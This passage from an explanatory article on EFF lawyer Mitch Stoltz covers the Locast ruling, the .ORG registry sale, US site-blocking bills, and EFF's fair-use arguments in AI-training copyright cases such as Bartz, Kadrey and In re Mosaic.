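In August 2021 the judge ruled that Locast did not qualify for the exception because it used viewers' contributions, which he treated as charges, to expand into new areas. EFF replied that Congress had created the exception to widen access, and that the ruling turned copyright into "a moat" around the networks. EFF's argument about the exception's purpose was reasonable, but the limit on charges gave the judge a basis for reading it more narrowly. The ruling also weakened the claim that the networks' suit was a sham, since antitrust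 law generally protects the right to sue and it is hard to call a winning case baseless. Locast, which had more than three million users, shut down within days.

### The .ORG sale and control of domain names

Stoltz has raised similar concerns about the companies that run domain names. A charity that has used a .ORG address for years cannot easily change it, so it has little choice but to pay if the price rises. Public Interest Registry (PIR), the nonprofit that runs .ORG, managed more than 10 million names when its parent, the Internet Society, agreed in November 2019 to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm.

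ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, had recently removed the limit on .ORG prices. It had also let PIR create new protections for "the rights of third parties", which EFF feared could become an excuse for censorship. Stoltz told EFF that the sale increased concerns that PIR would censor nonprofits whose work offended powerful companies or governments.

Ethos proposed a Stewardship Council to address such fears. At an ICANN public meeting in March 2020, Stoltz challenged the council's independence because PIR's board would choose the first members. EFF added that PIR could veto later ones. Stoltz also pointed out in a CircleID post that ICANN could stop the sale by ending PIR's contract.

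The Internet Governance Project thought the campaign focused on the wrong issue. It argued that the owner's identity would hardly matter if the registry contract contained stronger commitments. But ICANN had just removed the price limit from that same contract, so customers could not count on its terms lasting.

ICANN rejected the sale on 30 April 2020, and Public Interest Registry (PIR) confirmed in *Continued Stability for .ORG* that the parties had ended their agreement. Some years later, Domain Incite reported that PIR was still a nonprofit and had not raised its prices. Stoltz had less success when Ethos bought Donuts, which ran many other domain endings. He wrote to ICANN about the deal, but ICANN's chairman replied that the new owners met the technical and financial standards, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN waves off EFF concerns about the Ethos-Donuts deal*.

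Stoltz's objection to policing content through domain names extends beyond the .ORG dispute. A registry can take down a single page only by disabling the whole domain name, along with every other page and email address that uses it. On CircleID, Stoltz argued that ICANN's promise not to police speech had too many exceptions and that ICANN should keep content rules out of its contracts with registries. He had earlier criticised the Healthy Domains Initiative, an industry project, as another secretive deal between copyright owners and domain name companies.

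### Site blocking

In 2024, Stoltz opposed the film studios' proposal for court-ordered site blocking, which also acts on whole websites. The next year, Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced a bill that would let copyright owners obtain orders against foreign pirate sites. Internet providers and large services that translate domain names into numerical addresses would have to block those sites. TorrentFreak reported that Senator Thom Tillis proposed a similar bill with support from the film studios and record labels.

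Copyright owners struggle to stop infringing sites run from abroad because US courts cannot easily force the operators to obey. Blocking can at least make such sites harder to reach, and dozens of countries already use it. Rights holders admit that it won't end piracy but say it is better than doing nothing, according to TorrentFreak's *EFF Vows to Fight Back Against U.S. Site Blocking Bills*. Their case became more urgent after the Supreme Court narrowed internet providers' liability in 2026. TorrentFreak suggested that the ruling may also have eased the liability concerns that had led providers to oppose blocking laws.

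Joe Mullin, not Stoltz, wrote the EFF objections that TorrentFreak quoted in 2025. He argued that people can easily get around blocks and that blocking harms lawful sites that share an address or hosting service with a pirate site. In Italy, blocking had cut off Google Drive. But Italy's system works through a regulator, so it is only partly comparable to a bill that requires a court order.

Congress was still debating the Lofgren bill in July 2026. In *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy*, Butler urged lawmakers to reject it, citing a European study that found convenient legal services reduce piracy more effectively. Some copyright owners already seek blocking orders under existing law, and US courts have often granted them, according to EFF.

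## What part does he play in EFF's work on AI and copyright?

Stoltz directs EFF's intellectual property litigation, but other lawyers have been more visible in its work on AI. Kit Walsh, who worked with him on the 2015 jailbreaking request, is EFF's Director of AI and Access-to-Knowledge Legal Projects, according to an article in The Register that Currier quotes. Corynne McSherry and Tori Noble wrote EFF's posts on AI copyright cases in August and October 2026.

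Stoltz is listed as counsel on at least one EFF brief in an AI case. In April 2026, EFF supported Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, against music publishers who had sued it for copying song lyrics. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) lists McSherry, Stoltz and Noble as counsel, and McSherry signed it. The listing doesn't show how much of the argument Stoltz wrote. He is not named on the brief that EFF filed that August in another AI case, *In re Mosaic*, which lists only McSherry and Noble as counsel.

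He seems to have said little or nothing publicly about AI training under his own name, so the views on AI below are EFF's. His youtube-dl letter is relevant to the record companies' case against Udio's maker, but it is about a download tool, not AI.

Any quotation from Stoltz on AI and copyright would need checking, because at least one website has quoted EFF experts who don't exist. In a June 2026 post republished on Techdirt, EFF's Josh Richman named five nonexistent staff members whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director.

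### Why EFF thinks AI training is fair use

A large language model, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, learns from an enormous collection of text. The developer copies the text and runs software that finds statistical patterns in it, and the model uses those patterns to produce new text. Copying normally requires permission, so many of the lawsuits depend on whether this copying is fair use.

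EFF thinks training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. Its article *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) compares training to the copying that lets a search engine index the web. Courts have allowed that copying because it is transformative, meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose and doesn't replace the original. EFF also warns that if analysing a work required permission, scientists who use software to search thousands of papers would need licences too.

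Keith Kupferschmid runs the Copyright Alliance, which represents media companies and about two million individual creators. In The Capitol Forum's *How Courts Interpret Copyright in the Age of AI* (2025), he rejected a similar comparison with Google Books, a search tool that an appeals court allowed in 2015. He said Google had scanned books to help people find information in them, not to make new books. He added that Google had used legitimate copies and that nobody was selling licences for that purpose. His first point is the most important, because a language model can write something for people to read instead of the novel a search engine might lead them to.

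EFF argues that a court should judge the tool separately from what people later do with it. In the lyrics case, EFF compared Claude to the video recorder, which film companies had said would ruin them. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, the manufacturer, in 1984, and the studios went on to profit from video rentals. Noble and McSherry (2026) add in *EFF to Courts* that portrait painters once feared the camera. These examples are a good reason to distrust predictions of disaster, but a video recorder could only copy the studios' programmes, not write new ones.

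### The first rulings

*Gen AI Class Action Key Decisions and Trends in 2025* (Donoho, 2025) describes a three-way split among court decisions on AI training by late 2025. The first major ruling went against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which had used headnotes, the short summaries in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, to build a search tool that found relevant court cases. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware held that this was not fair use, according to the law firm McKool Smith. Ross's tool pointed users to existing cases, so the decision doesn't settle the question for programs that write new text.

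Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025) reported Ross's argument that copyright should not protect the headnotes at all. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), which has Noble's name on the cover, supported Ross. Public.Resource.Org, which Stoltz had helped defend in the safety standards case, joined the brief, as did library groups and the Internet Archive.

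The federal court in Northern California issued two rulings that June. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training on books "transformative—spectacularly so", a phrase EFF quotes. But he did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. EFF has praised his reasoning on training but says it disagrees with other parts of the decision.

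Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Kupferschmid thinks Meta won largely because the authors didn't present the right evidence, and that the judge showed future plaintiffs how they might win. Chhabria suggested that a flood of AI-generated books might harm authors enough to defeat fair use, even if none of the new books copied theirs. He also rejected Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching a person to write.

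### *In re Mosaic* and pirated books

EFF addressed both disputed questions, pirated sources and competition from AI output, in *In re Mosaic*. Novelists are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over language models trained on collections that included infringing copies of books. In August 2026 EFF asked the court to rule for the developers without a trial. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other publishing groups asked for permission to file a brief opposing the developers. Judge Charles Breyer was due to hear the matter on 30 October.

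According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), the authors in the case argue that training cannot be fair use unless the developer lawfully acquired every copy in its dataset. Kupferschmid similarly says that use of a pirate source should be an "all-out disqualifier". The argument is intuitive, since a company with enough money to train a language model can presumably afford to buy books. Kupferschmid distinguishes older cases such as *Sega v. Accolade*, which Stoltz had relied on in "The Penguin Paradox", because the defendants there copied a single program to make something compatible, while AI companies copied millions of works.

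EFF replied that calling a download piracy assumes the copying was unlawful, when that depends on whether it was fair use. It had made a similar argument in *Kadrey*. EFF also pointed out that the Supreme Court has questioned whether a user's good or bad faith matters, and has said that fair use "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". To show why, EFF borrowed an example from a copyright treatise, in which an undercover reporter lies to get access to a politician's private papers. The public would lose something valuable if the lie made it illegal to publish the contents.

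The reporter supports EFF's argument better than most AI developers do, because the reporter couldn't have bought a politician's private papers, while developers could have bought many of the books in a pirate collection. EFF is right that Alsup didn't adopt a rule against every use of pirated copies, but he said he doubted that such a use could be fair, and Anthropic still faced claims over its library. The facts in *Mosaic* help EFF more, because the developers had not compiled the collections themselves.

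EFF's other concern is the effect on shared datasets. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, has gathered more than 9.5 petabytes of web material and made it available to anyone. EFF cites a study which found that developers used Common Crawl data to build at least 64 per cent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023. Any collection that size contains some infringing material, so a strict rule about sources could make the whole collection risky to use. A court could avoid much of this damage with a narrower rule against knowingly downloading books from pirate sites.

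### Who would pay for licences?

Some AI companies already buy licences for training data, and Kupferschmid argues that a broad fair use ruling would destroy this growing market. Authors would then lose money that companies have shown they are willing to pay.

EFF calls this reasoning circular. Every fair use deprives the owner of a fee they could have charged if the use were not fair, so counting that fee as harm would decide almost every case against the user. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both refused to count lost income from training licences. EFF also suggested that companies buy some licences mainly to avoid being sued, in which case the deals are weak evidence of what the law requires.

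It also doubts that licensing could work on this scale. A developer using Common Crawl would have to find the owners of countless web pages, some of them copied more than a decade ago. The law professor Matthew Sag, whom EFF cites, says there aren't enough large rights holders to supply a full training set. Even Kupferschmid accepts that AI companies cannot license everything, and says fair use exists to decide what they must license. Common Crawl is the hardest example for his side, because licensing the whole web would be much harder than licensing books from a few large publishers.

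EFF expects a general licensing requirement to help the richest companies, because they could pay while universities, nonprofits and new companies could not. This fits the concern about monopoly in Stoltz's antitrust work. The prediction is plausible, but free training data also benefits the largest companies, which already have more computing power. Congress could also set lower fees for small developers or exempt them, which would weaken EFF's objection.

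The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has considered a standard way for websites to state whether AI companies may use their pages. In its review of 2025, EFF said the proposals would effectively let websites veto fair uses, including web search and research, and that it had helped defeat the most dangerous parts. However, a standard signal would let small publishers refuse AI use cheaply, without hiring a lawyer.

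### Competition from AI output

The authors' other main argument is market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands more, and readers may buy those even if none copies a particular book. According to JSK Fellowships, law professors supporting the authors in *Kadrey* argued in a brief that training is not transformative because its purpose is to help create works that compete with the originals in the same markets. In the lyrics case, the music publishers said every AI-generated song on Spotify reduces their share of the royalties.

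The US Copyright Office had proposed a version of this theory in a 2025 draft report. In a post that Techdirt republished as *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, EFF objected that no court had ever endorsed it. But within weeks, Chhabria discussed it favourably in *Kadrey*, although his ruling for Meta didn't depend on it.

EFF's main reply is that copyright protects an author's expression, not a genre or style. Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, can sue someone who copies her books but can't stop others from writing romances. In the *Mosaic* brief, EFF cited Naomi Novik, who learned to write by producing fan fiction and later published fantasy novels. If competition from dissimilar books counted against fair use, it could have counted against her fan fiction. EFF also argued that people who use a model to write competing books are responsible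 for that use, and that the law has separate rules for when a toolmaker shares responsibility.

Novik's example shows the danger of a broad rule, but Chhabria was worried about scale, and one writer could never have filled a market. EFF's legal argument is stronger than the comparison with Novik because it doesn't depend on the number of competing books. Still, the fourth fair use factor refers to the effect on the market for the original, and a judge could read those words more broadly than EFF does.

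EFF also cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as evidence that large models are unlikely to produce infringing works, because each training example matters less as the dataset grows. Infringement is still possible, and The New York Times has sued over ChatGPT outputs that it says are too close to its articles. Those claims are easier to fit within existing law than claims of market dilution, because they concern the copying of particular works.

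Much of the rest of the brief describes people who benefit from AI. California news organisations used OpenAI's models to build a searchable database of about 1.5 million pages of police records, and an app called Be My AI describes images to blind people. These benefits are real, but they don't show that the tools would disappear if developers had to pay for some of their training data. EFF accepts that workers have good reason to worry about automation. It thinks governments should protect them in ways other than copyright, because stronger copyright has never stopped employers from automating jobs.

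EFF filed the *Mosaic* brief jointly with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group whose partners include companies that develop generative AI. EFF says it speaks for members of the public whom neither side represents. Its arguments should be judged on their merits, but here they also served the interests of Chamber of Progress's backers.

### The OpenAI cases and section 1202

A federal court in New York is now considering the same questions in a large group of copyright cases against OpenAI. On 1 September 2026, the Department of Justice sided with OpenAI on training in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the department argued that a ruling against fair use would help foreign rivals and hold back science. The department also rejected market dilution, a position Sag welcomed. EFF filed its own brief on 30 October. In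 *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026) stressed the effects on researchers, artists, journalists and people with disabilities.

EFF had a clearer success on section 1202, the DMCA's ban on removing copyright information. Programmers who had posted code on GitHub sued OpenAI and Microsoft, which had trained models on code from the site. The programmers said the models produced code similar to theirs without the copyright information. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim on 16 September and agreed with EFF's brief. The decision makes it harder for copyright owners to use section 1202 against AI companies, but it doesn't decide whether training is fair use.

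The GitHub case also raises an issue similar to one in "The Penguin Paradox", in which Stoltz argued that courts should narrow fair use for closed products built on shared code. AI companies can now train models on shared code and keep those models closed. The brief in the lyrics case, which does carry his name, defends fair use for training without making an exception for closed models.
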